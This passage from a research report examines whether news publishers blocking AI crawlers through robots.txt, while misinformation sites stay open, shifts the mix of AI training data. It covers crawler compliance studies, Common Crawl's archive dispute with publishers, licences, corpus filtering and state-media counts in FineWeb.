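In an experiment on existing sites, a researcher could write to a random half of the misinformation sites without a full disallow, explain that AI companies may be collecting their articles, and include the few lines needed to refuse. The other half would get no message. About 450 such sites have a valid file, which is enough because distinguishing a 5% response rate from a 15% one takes about 140 sites in each half. If many owners added the lines, neglect would explain much of their earlier openness. If hardly any did, the result would be harder to interpret, because it wouldn't distinguish owners who rejected the suggestion from those who never opened the email.

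## Estimating how far the gap could change the mix of training data

Whatever explains the access gap, the argument that it worsens training data has two premises:

1. AI crawlers obey robots.txt.
2. Reputable sites close themselves to these crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

If both are true, misinformation makes up a larger share of the news that crawlers collect than of the news on the web. This excludes articles that developers get through licences or older archives.

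### A cautious version and a strong one

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues write that leaving misinformation sites open "may increase the likelihood that their content is collected and reused". They didn't examine any training data, and they acknowledge that they can't link a site's rules to its presence in a corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti likewise conclude only that uneven blocking "may skew" training datasets towards low-quality or polarised content.

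Brewster and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that because most high-quality sites block AI crawlers, models "must rely disproportionately" on low-quality ones, and that this helps explain why chatbots spread false claims. Elsewhere in the article they are less sure, writing that chatbots "may be forced" to use weaker sources and that nobody outside the companies can know for certain which sources influence the answers. NewsGuard now uses a version of the stronger claim to promote its own chatbot, saying that the large models have "lost access to top quality news" from many of the best publishers.

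"Disproportionately" is defensible if it means "more than their share of the web", but NewsGuard's counts don't support the article's headline claim that chatbots are "Relying Instead on Low-Quality Sources". Based on NewsGuard's percentages, about 137 high-quality, 40 medium-quality and 21 low-quality sites allowed all seven crawlers. The share of low-quality sites more than doubled, from 4.6% of the whole sample to about 11% of these fully open sites. But a crawler that visited only the fully open sites would still find more than six high-quality sites for every low-quality one.

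### The arithmetic

Suppose that a crawler would collect *r* reputable pages and *m* misinformation pages if no site restricted it. A share *R* of the reputable pages and a share *M* of the misinformation pages are behind a full disallow. Compliance, *c*, is the share of those closed pages that the crawler really leaves alone. It then collects *r*(1 − *cR*) reputable pages and *m*(1 − *cM*) misinformation pages, so the odds of misinformation (the number of misinformation pages per reputable page) become

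$$\frac{m}{r} \times \frac{1 - cM}{1 - cR}$$

The second fraction is the multiplier. In May 2025, 48.31% of reputable sites and 3.14% of misinformation sites fully disallowed CCBot. With full compliance, the multiplier is 0.9686 / 0.5169 = 1.87.

If misinformation starts at 10% of the pages, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.87 gives 0.208, which is a share of 0.208 / 1.208, or about 17%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 pages, along with some weaker assumptions:

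| Assumption | Reputable pages collected | Misinformation pages collected | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Full compliance | 465 | 97 | 17% |
| 70% compliance | 596 | 98 | 14% |
| Full compliance, but half the pages predate the blocks | 683 | 98 | 13% |
| 70% compliance, and half the pages predate the blocks | 748 | 99 | 12% |

(Pages that a crawler collected before the block have the same effect as disobedience, so the fourth row uses *c* = 0.5 and the last uses *c* = 0.35.)

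The 10% starting share, the 70% compliance and the half of pages that predate the blocks are all illustrative assumptions. Only the two blocking rates are measurements, and they are shares of sites, which the calculation treats as shares of pages. The result depends heavily on the starting share. With full compliance, a starting share of 1% would become just under 2%, while 30% would become about 45%.

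The multiplier depends almost entirely on the reputable sites, because so few misinformation sites block CCBot that the numerator stays close to 1. In September 2023, when 4.8% of reputable sites disallowed CCBot, the multiplier was 1.04. In May 2025 it was 2.0 for GPTBot and 1.7 for ClaudeBot. If outright refusals also count, the multiplier for ClaudeBot is between 1.4 and 1.7, which would raise a 10% share to between 13% and 16%.

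### Less reputable news, but no more misinformation

In the full-compliance row, the number of misinformation pages falls slightly, from 100 to 97, but their share rises because almost half of the reputable pages are missing. A model would therefore have fewer accurate articles to learn from, without having more false ones on the same subjects. This could still matter if accurate coverage keeps a model from picking up false claims.

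The effect also looks much smaller against a whole corpus, because news is a small part of most web text. Suppose news is 5% of a corpus and misinformation is 10% of the news. Misinformation is then 0.5% of the corpus, and it stays at about 0.5% if only news sites block crawlers. The 5% is also illustrative, but it is probably not far off. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed the articles of 1,158 news publishers from a web corpus that already left out sites with opt-outs, and the corpus shrank by only about 4%.

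The two-group formula leaves out outlets with mixed factual reporting, which would gain much of the share that reputable outlets lose. Suppose that 50% of news pages come from outlets with high factual reporting, 40% from mixed ones and 10% from inaccurate ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4%, 8.4% and 3.7% of these groups, respectively, block GPTBot. At those rates, a crawler that obeyed the blocks would collect 33% of its news pages from high-factual outlets, 53% from mixed ones and 14% from inaccurate ones. The mixed outlets' share would rise by 13 points and the inaccurate outlets' share by four.

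The shift should be largest for recent events. A corpus can contain plenty of reputable reporting on the 2016 US election, because crawlers collected it years before the blocks. No page about a story that broke in 2026 predates the blocks, so the full multiplier applies. An average over old and new pages, like the 13% in the table, hides this difference. In *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of the sites behind C4 and other corpora, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) similarly expected restrictions to push training data away from news and forums and towards older content.

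### Large publishers count for more

The 48.31% is a share of sites, so a newspaper with a million articles counts the same as a local site with 500. If larger publishers block more often, the share of reputable *pages* behind a full disallow is higher than the share of sites.

Sites that supply a lot of text seem more likely than others to restrict AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study of AI opt-outs on European websites, cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains. Those figures cover all kinds of sites, but some of the largest news publishers were also strict early on. Brewster and colleagues found that Yahoo and the Washington Post both disallowed all seven crawlers in 2024.

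BuzzStream found in late 2025 that 75% of top news sites blocked CCBot. If the same share of reputable pages were closed and the blocking rate for misinformation stayed at 3.14%, the multiplier would be 3.9, and a 10% starting share would become 30%. That estimate is probably too high, because Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site, which limits how far the biggest publishers dominate its archive, and the biggest misinformation sites may also block more often than the small ones. Still, the site-based figure of 17% could easily be too low for a crawler that obeys the rules.

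### Developers who obey the rules are affected most

A developer that ignores robots.txt has a compliance of zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the mix doesn't change. The more closely a developer follows publishers' wishes, the larger the shift in the mix.

Some developers exclude more than the protocol requires. Common Crawl applies a site's rules only when it crawls, so its archive keeps pages from sites that have since restricted crawling. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model whose developers filtered FineWeb and its multilingual successor to exclude sites that had opted out of popular AI crawlers, including material collected before the opt-out. The filtering removed more tokens from English text than from text in other languages.

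This kind of filter takes away the cushion that older pages provide. It can also remove a site for blocking any one of several crawlers, in which case the relevant rates are closer to 60.0% and 9.1% than to the CCBot figures. Those would give a multiplier of 2.3 and turn 10% into about 20%. (The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the 60.0% counts 63 crawler names and such filters use shorter lists.)

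Fan and colleagues measured what a similar filter removes. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value, and dropped every document from a site that disallowed any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. News articles became a smaller share of the text and personal blogs a larger one, but the overall distribution of topics and formats barely changed. The shift from news toward blogs fits the argument, but the researchers didn't sort the news by accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the misinformation share rose.

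A developer that obeys crawler restrictions can still improve the mix by dropping known misinformation sites or, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest, by adjusting how often it samples each kind of source. In the full-compliance example, using each reputable page 1.87 times as often would bring misinformation back to 10%. But repeating those pages can't replace the reporting the developer never collected.

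### A possible feedback loop

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Some misinformation sites publish falsehoods written by AI. If those sites stay open to crawlers, the crawlers collect the text, new models learn from it, and people use the models to write more articles with the same falsehoods. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

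By March 2026, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" for NewsGuard, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. These sites publish a substantial amount of AI-written content without significant human oversight, look like ordinary news sites, and don't clearly disclose their use of AI. The researchers report that such sites are often the first to publish a false claim. NewsGuard, which sells a service for detecting them, says the number more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 a month. Totals depend heavily on who is counting. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone. Neither count shows how many of the sites restrict AI crawlers, so it is only an assumption that they are as open as other misinformation sites.

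Crawlers collect AI-written text in large amounts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of Common Crawl pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on an analysis of 5.1 million pages and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share was 11.6% on the most central domains in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. Quality filters don't reliably keep this material out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked only at pages that had passed a filter designed for training data, and still classified 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written.

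Most of this AI-written text is probably not misinformation. About 80% of the machine-written sites in He and Govindan's study were run with a clear financial motive, and many belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Newspapers also use AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected it in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025. The amount of AI-written text in a crawl is therefore a poor guide to the amount of false text.

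The evidence is weakest for the step in which new models learn the falsehoods. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) describes this step mathematically. It assumes that each new AI system trains partly on older data and partly on social content that may contain errors. Under these assumptions, quality deteriorates faster once errors have entered the loop, but this hasn't been measured in real training runs. Some evidence suggests that closing reputable sites could make models more vulnerable to falsehoods. Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without the opted-out pages, and the model trained without those pages did worse on factual questions that had been altered to mislead it.

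*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested whether AI writers pass on falsehoods from earlier AI articles. In each of five rounds, two AI writers produced short articles from a set of sources in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones. From the third round, one version gave the writers the previous round's AI articles, while the other gave them outside material of the same length. Across 12 factual claims and four models, recirculating the AI articles raised the share of final articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points. The share that endorsed the claim fell by 8.33 points, so the writers more often repeated it without endorsing it.

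This only partly supports the loop. Liu didn't retrain the models, so the experiment is closer to a chatbot reading web pages than to a model learning from a corpus. When Liu removed the false details from the earlier AI articles, the writers reproduced the errors about as often as before, presumably because the other sources still contained them.

Even if every step in the loop works, the number of false pages won't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose that each false page a crawler collects eventually leads to *g* new ones. If *g* is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *g*) times the original number, so a *g* of 0.2 would add 25%. The total keeps growing only if *g* is 1 or more, and nobody seems to have estimated *g*.

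## Why an access rule does not show what a corpus contains

Estimating the mix of training data from blocking rates, as the odds formula does, requires assuming that pages that block crawlers stay out of a corpus and pages that allow them get in. Both assumptions often fail. A newspaper's articles can enter a model's training data through a licence, an old archive or another site's copy, even if the newspaper blocks every AI crawler. Filtering can also remove a propaganda site's pages after crawlers have collected them.

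### How well crawlers obey

For six months from September 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt on two small websites. One site barred all crawlers with a wildcard rule, and the other listed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. ByteSpider read the rules and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting robots.txt, though it obeyed the file when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the sites.

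*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a busy Duke University website. The researchers changed the site's robots.txt file every two weeks, going from almost no restrictions to a full disallow for all but eight bots, most of them search crawlers. Under a full disallow, a bot may request only robots.txt, so they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to that file. When the rules left one section of the site open, requests to that section also counted as compliant.

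| Crawler | Compliance with one section open | Compliance with the whole site closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| ByteSpider | 0% | 2.8% |

The last column matters most for news because very few news sites restrict a crawler only partially. GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 100% in that column, so the 70% compliance rate used to illustrate the odds formula looks too low for them, though it is far too high for ByteSpider. GPTBot may have scored poorly with one section open because it was still using an older copy of the file. CCBot collects pages for the open corpora, but it doesn't appear in the results for individual bots, so there is less evidence that it obeys.

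A new rule can also take a while to have any effect. Google's standard is to check robots.txt every 24 hours, but Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week.

Some crawlers never request robots.txt, and others misread it. Liu and colleagues tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested the file, one rarely did, one requested it incorrectly because of a bug, and only one fetched and obeyed it. The researchers also estimated that a parser written for an earlier academic study had an error rate of 10%. A crawler with a similar parser could fetch disallowed pages even if its operator meant to obey the rules.

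All these tests identify crawlers mainly by their declared names, so the tests can't show what a company collects under another name or through a browser that looks like an ordinary visitor. Scrapers often use headless browsers, which run without a window. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, these browsers had a compliance rate of 1.1% when the whole site was closed. A Cloudflare investigation from August 2025, cited in *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), found that Perplexity used undeclared user agents and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

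*State of the AI Bots*, a report from TollBit, which charges bots for access, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday. But these totals mix training crawlers with bots that fetch pages for live answers, and Digiday reports that ChatGPT was the worst offender, which suggests that live fetching is a large part of the problem. TollBit's figure for the first half of 2026 excludes training crawlers. According to PPC Land, about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that the site had disallowed. A rise in fetching that violates robots.txt is bad for publishers, but it doesn't show that more closed articles are going into training data.

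### Older pages and the dispute over Common Crawl

A robots.txt rule has no effect on pages that a crawler has already collected, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in autumn 2023 could still have ten years of articles in FineWeb. Some developers remove such pages afterwards, as the Apertus team did, but the protocol doesn't require it.

Publishers who want their old articles out of Common Crawl's archive must ask Common Crawl to remove them, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that articles from the New York Times and Danish publishers were still available in the archive, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove the Times articles and had confirmed the Danish request. The magazine wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

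Common Crawl's executive director denied it the same day. *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) explains that the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools.

Even by this account, the articles stay in the older files, and any developer who downloaded those files has them too. A "no captures" result for a newspaper in Common Crawl's index doesn't prove that the archive has none of its pages, and Skrenta himself writes that the index isn't designed to confirm removals. The two sides therefore agree more about the facts than their argument suggests, and mostly disagree about whether Common Crawl was honest with publishers about them.

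They also disagree about paywalls. Publishers say that the archive contains subscriber-only articles, while Skrenta says that CCBot doesn't log in anywhere or go behind paywalls. Both could be true, because some paywalls send the whole article to every visitor and then hide it with a script in the reader's browser. A crawler that doesn't run the script gets the full text.

Two American trade associations wrote to Common Crawl in 2026. The News/Media Alliance accused it of not honouring requests to remove content it had already taken. According to MediaPost's *Lecturing Common Crawl*, the alliance wants Common Crawl to delete articles when publishers ask, prohibit AI uses in its terms, and add a warning about this ban to its public registry of sites that have opted out.

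In June, Digital Content Next, which represents many large US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the association told Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and to remove what it already had. The association argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers shouldn't have to ask. It also alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed that it was following a publisher's instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The association's lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to misrepresentation.

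Skrenta declined to comment on that letter, which seems to be the latest public step in the dispute. He told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop open standards for publishers to express their preferences. Such standards would help with future crawls, but the letter also concerns pages already in the archive.

The registry lists the BBC, The Guardian, the Associated Press and many other publishers, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites. A developer could use it to filter every old snapshot, but nothing requires this, so a newspaper's name on the registry shows only that the newspaper objected.

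The Common Crawl archive is important because so many models have been trained on data from it. Tobitt notes that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

### Licences

A publisher can refuse crawlers in general and still license its articles to one company. The Wall Street Journal's robots.txt file disallows every bot the paper hasn't approved, but its parent company, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. The Journal's articles may therefore be available to OpenAI and missing from another developer's recent data.

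Licensing deals also lead publishers to change their robots.txt files. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular websites and found that 484 of them removed a rule against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. But a file without such a rule doesn't prove that there is a deal. More than ten sites owned by the publisher Future PLC dropped their GPTBot rules in May 2024, and its chief executive said in August 2024 that the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

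These reversals make today's robots.txt file a poor guide to older training data. Wired, a Condé Nast magazine, was among the sites that removed their rule. A researcher who read its file only after the change would count Wired as open, although the file had disallowed GPTBot for part of the time while OpenAI was collecting pages.

A licensing deal doesn't prove that a company trained on the publisher's text either. Some of the agreements require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages in its answers, and outsiders usually can't see how much of the licensed text a company uses for training.

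### Copies, resellers and web archives

Reuters allows only approved bots on its own site, but its customers also publish Reuters stories on their sites. Each of those sites has its own robots.txt file, and if one allows CCBot, the story can enter Common Crawl under that site's address. Article text can also enter through long quotations, forum reposts, and unauthorized copies.

Anyone who searches a corpus for an outlet's domain will miss text that other sites copied from the outlet. The amount can be large. Researchers who looked for state media text in an open corpus found most of the matches outside known news and government domains. Other sites can copy false stories too, so a misinformation site's claims could be in a corpus even if the site blocked every crawler.

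AI developers may also get news text from companies that sell web data. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that in November 2026 the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accused Brave Software, which runs a browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data. If the accusation is right, those newspapers' rules against GPTBot and ClaudeBot did not keep that text from AI developers, because neither crawler had to visit the newspapers' sites to get it.

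Publishers have similar worries about the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. An AI company could take a newspaper's articles from there without sending a crawler to the newspaper's site. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* quotes Robert Hahn of The Guardian as saying that the Archive's programming interface "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into".

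*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 382 news sites disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Archive in May 2026, up from 241 in January. Of these, 342 were local outlets. Many belong to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the US, so a few companies' decisions again account for a large number of sites.

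The evidence that AI companies take news articles from the Wayback Machine is weak. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this happened to its articles. The Next Web mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major training datasets, but the Archive holds much more than news. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the publishers' reasoning "unfounded" because the Archive already limits bulk downloads.

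The new rules may also achieve less than publishers hope. They don't delete copies that the Archive made earlier, and some name a bot, ia_archiver-web.archive.org, that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. The Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer follow robots.txt in every case, although it seems to be following these recent rules, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. The rules could also affect research into the access gap, since the figures for 2023 to 2025 rely on the Archive's copies of robots.txt files.

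### Open pages that never reach the model

Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that allowed GPTBot by name. The sites that explicitly allowed AI crawlers included well-known right-wing misinformation sites, which the researchers suggest may want to spread misinformation to language models. But allowing a crawler doesn't guarantee that a site's content ends up in the training data. Common Crawl takes only a sample of most sites, and every corpus builder then discards much of what the crawler collected.

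TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, shows how much can happen at this stage. As Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe, most of its text comes from existing web collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb 2, so other teams had already filtered much of it. Tilde's team looked at the 300 most common domains in each language, still found plenty of unsafe and low-quality sources, and filtered the text again:

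1. They dropped sites on public blocklists and on their own. They also dropped domains with pornographic keywords and those with more than four subdomains, which are usually spam.

2. They removed repeated lines, then looked for near-duplicates with a tool called Onion. It breaks each paragraph into overlapping runs of five words and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of those runs have appeared before. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, the whole document counts as one.

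3. They removed documents with an unusual form, such as those with fewer than 50 words, more than 11% digits, or too little punctuation.

4. They removed Russian state propaganda.

In the last step, the team first used blocklists of websites linked to propaganda and disinformation. Several EU countries ban such sites, and Latvia's media regulator publishes a list. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western content and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the researchers sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by words that often appear together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

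None of these steps depended on a site's robots.txt rules, so a state outlet could have allowed every crawler and still had its pages left out of the corpus.

The 5% measures how many documents were deleted, not how much propaganda there was. A cluster about the war in Ukraine would contain independent Russian-language reporting as well as state media, and a cluster about history would contain ordinary history articles. The method also covered only Russian, so the same propaganda translated into English or Latvian would have passed unless the site was on a blocklist. The team probably accepted these errors because sorting the documents by accuracy would have been far harder than by topic.

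Propaganda remained after the blocklists were applied, which suggests that removing known outlets doesn't remove their message, presumably because other sites repeat it or hold the same views.

### What ordinary filters do to misinformation

Few developers describe a filter that is as political as Tilde's. Most simple filters, like the thresholds in Tilde's third step, check a text's form rather than its truth, so they let well-written falsehoods through.

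Some developers also use a trained quality filter, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text they consider good, which usually includes reference works or well-regarded pages. Such a filter may still miss misinformation. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and found that its scores didn't correspond to factual accuracy. The filter favoured newspapers from larger schools in wealthier and better-educated areas. The study covered one type of filter from several years ago, and newer filters may behave differently.

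Deduplication could raise or lower the share of misinformation in a corpus. If a network of imitation local papers publishes one false story on 200 sites, a good deduplication step keeps only one copy. It does the same to a Reuters report carried by 200 real newspapers. The effect depends on which kind of site duplicates more text and on how the developer applies the step. Tilde's team couldn't deduplicate its English text with Onion because there was too much of it, and FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

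A researcher could estimate the effect of filtering fairly easily by counting the pages from sites on the MBFC lists in a raw Common Crawl snapshot, then counting them again after each filter. Filtering would offset part of the access gap if misinformation sites lost a larger share of their pages than reputable sites did, and would add to the gap if they lost a smaller share. Without such counts for the main corpora, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

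### Which crawler and which use a rule covers

An access rule is evidence about a corpus only if it covers the crawler that collected the text. For the open corpora, that crawler is CCBot. A rule for a retrieval crawler such as ChatGPT-User is not evidence about training.

Crawlers' names don't always match their uses. Meta's documentation gives a separate name, Meta-ExternalFetcher, for the crawler that opens pages at a user's request. Liu and colleagues never saw that name. They found that Meta used two other names, both for those visits and for collecting training data. A site owner who relied on the documentation could therefore have blocked the wrong name. Other crawlers have several purposes, so their names don't show what the company did with a page. Chowdhury reports that such crawlers, including Google's, made more than 36% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified in June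 2026.

A site's terms of service may also forbid AI training while its robots.txt file admits every training crawler. Such a site would count as open in a tally of robots.txt rules. Chowdhury cites the audit by Longpre and colleagues, in which terms-of-service restrictions covered 45% of C4 and often conflicted with the same sites' robots.txt files.

Newer signals let site owners state more precisely how their content may be used. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, which Mehri and colleagues describe, adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. An IETF working group is drafting a similar standard vocabulary, but Chowdhury notes that the group's charter excludes enforcement. These signals will make owners' preferences clearer, but they won't make it easier to see what a developer has collected.

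The legal force of robots.txt differs between the United States and the European Union. Kim and colleagues note that the file isn't binding by itself in the US, although Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite research arguing that ignoring it may have legal consequences. American courts are still considering the broader question of whether companies may train on copyrighted articles without permission. The owners of nearly 400 newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in June 2026, according to London Mercury's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*, and Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) shows that local news groups were still filing arguments about AI scraping in November. EU law gives an opt-out more weight. Its copyright rules generally let companies mine text they can lawfully access unless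 the owner has reserved that right, and a robots.txt rule may count as such a reservation. Liu and colleagues also cite the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which required signatories to respect robots.txt.

### What a rule allows one to conclude

The relevant rule is the one a site had for a crawler on the date that crawler collected the site's pages. Archived robots.txt files can show this rule.

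| Site's rule for the crawler | When the crawler collected the pages | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Early, before the site added the rule | The rule says nothing about these pages. They may well be in the corpus, unless the developer later removed sites that had opted out. |
| Closed | Late, after the site added the rule | Pages from the site's own address are probably absent if the crawler obeys robots.txt. The same text may still be present through a copy, a licence or an archive. |
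| Open | Early, before most publishers had rules | The pages may be present, but so may those of sites that have since closed. Sampling and filtering decide which ones remain. |
| Open | Late, after many publishers had closed their sites | The pages are more likely to be present than those of a closed site, but filters or blocklists may have removed them. If the site is open only now, it may have been closed at the time. |

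## Measuring which outlets appear in open training corpora

Open corpora such as FineWeb record the web address of every page, so researchers can check which outlets are in them instead of guessing what crawlers collected. They take a list of outlets, find each one's domain, and count the pages from that domain. This method misses copies of an outlet's articles on other sites.

In an early count, The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 in 2023. Google's patent database came first, Wikipedia second and the document library Scribd third, and journalism was among the industries that supplied the most text. C4 dates from April 2019, so the ranking shows the mix of sources before publishers began to restrict AI crawlers. Measuring how that mix changed requires a corpus with many crawls, such as FineWeb.

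### State media in FineWeb

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted the pages of state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 640 outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets' newspapers, channels and agencies, and the researchers checked them by hand. This gave 1,183 addresses in 173 countries.
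2. They extracted every page from those addresses in the English FineWeb, which by then ran from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and in FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, which ends in mid-2024.
3. They dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 pages and languages with fewer than 100,000. That left 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.
4. They reduced State Media Monitor's seven labels to two. "Controlled" covers state-controlled outlets and the public or private ones that a government has captured. "Independent" covers the other four labels, which include public broadcasters such as the BBC.

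The 118 million articles include repeats from different crawls. Counting each address once leaves 58 million articles and reduces the English part from 79 million to 21 million. Li and colleagues kept the repeats in their audit because training on FineWeb would include them too.

In the English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025. A selection of their crawl-by-crawl figures shows when it rose:

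| Crawl (year and week) | Controlled share of state-media pages | State media's share of all English pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, week 20 | 38.6% | 0.4% |
| 2016, week 36 | 36.0% | 0.5% |
| 2016, week 40 | 59.8% | 0.6% |
| 2022, week 33 | 61.1% | 0.3% |
| 2022, week 40 | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| 2023, week 50 | 69.8% | 0.2% |
| 2024, week 10 | 80.9% | 0.2% |
| 2025, week 8 | 85.1% | 0.2% |
| 2025, week 13 | 91.0% | 0.2% |
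| 2025, week 26 | 93.1% | 0.2% |

The largest single step in the rise from 39% to 93% came in autumn 2016, years before anyone was opting out of AI training, so a large part of the rise has nothing to do with AI crawlers. Li and colleagues found that the number of controlled pages more than doubled at that point while the number of independent pages held steady. Such an abrupt change between two consecutive crawls suggests that Common Crawl had started to cover controlled sites more fully, rather than that governments were suddenly publishing twice as much.

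Li and colleagues attribute the later rise in the controlled share to publishers opting out, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They date this rise to late 2024, but in their figures the controlled share rose by 11 points between the last crawl of 2023 and the first of 2024, stayed near 80% for the rest of that year, and then rose by 6 points between February and March 2025.

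### Whether opt-outs caused the later rise

The page counts fit the explanation. The published percentages imply that independent state media fell from about 0.06% of all English pages at the end of 2023 to 0.01% in June 2025, while controlled state media rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The 2023 figures are rough because the published shares have only one decimal place. A general change in how Common Crawl samples the web, or in FineWeb's filters, would probably have reduced both groups.

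But Li and colleagues inferred the cause from these counts without comparing them with the outlets' robots.txt files. An outlet's pages can also disappear because its server blocks CCBot, because the outlet has asked Common Crawl to exclude it, or because a redesign has made the site harder to crawl. The first two are also ways of opting out, so they would fit the broader claim, but a redesign would not.

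The evidence from timing is mixed. Among reputable news sites, blocking of CCBot rose most steeply in the last four months of 2023, just before the first jump in the controlled share of state media. But blocking kept rising during 2024, when the controlled share hardly moved, and was flat in early 2025, when the controlled share jumped again. The controlled share had also risen by 7 points between two crawls in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so jumps of this size evidently happen for other reasons too.

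The explanation would be easy to check because the dataset is public and gives each page's outlet and date, and Common Crawl's archive contains dated copies of robots.txt files. If opt-outs are the cause, the pages of the largest independent broadcasters should disappear in the first crawl after each broadcaster blocked CCBot.

### Why the shift is so much larger than blocking rates predict

Based on the share of sites that disallow CCBot, the odds of misinformation among news pages should roughly double. The shift in state media was much larger. Controlled outlets supplied about 60% of state-media pages for most of the period from late 2016, and 93% at the end, so the odds of a page being controlled rather than independent grew by a factor of

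$$\frac{0.93/0.07}{0.60/0.40} = \frac{13.3}{1.5} \approx 9$$

The ninefold figure somewhat favors the opt-out explanation, because the controlled share had already reached 70% by the end of 2023. After that, the odds grew about sixfold. For opt-outs to explain even that increase, about 83% of the independent pages would have to disappear if the controlled outlets lost none, but only 48% of reputable news sites disallowed CCBot in May 2025.

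A few large outlets could account for the difference. Suppose five of 50 independent outlets supply 85% of the pages. If those five opt out, only 10% of outlets are lost, and a calculation based on the share of sites would predict that the odds rise by a factor of 1.1. But 85% of the pages are gone, so the odds actually rise by a factor of 6.7.

Independent state media in English are similarly concentrated. By Li and colleagues' page totals, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland supply more than four fifths of the independent pages. Most pages from the last four countries presumably come from one national broadcaster in each. The BBC is in Common Crawl's opt-out registry. Concentration would also explain why the controlled share rose in steps instead of following the gradual growth in blocking across thousands of newspapers.

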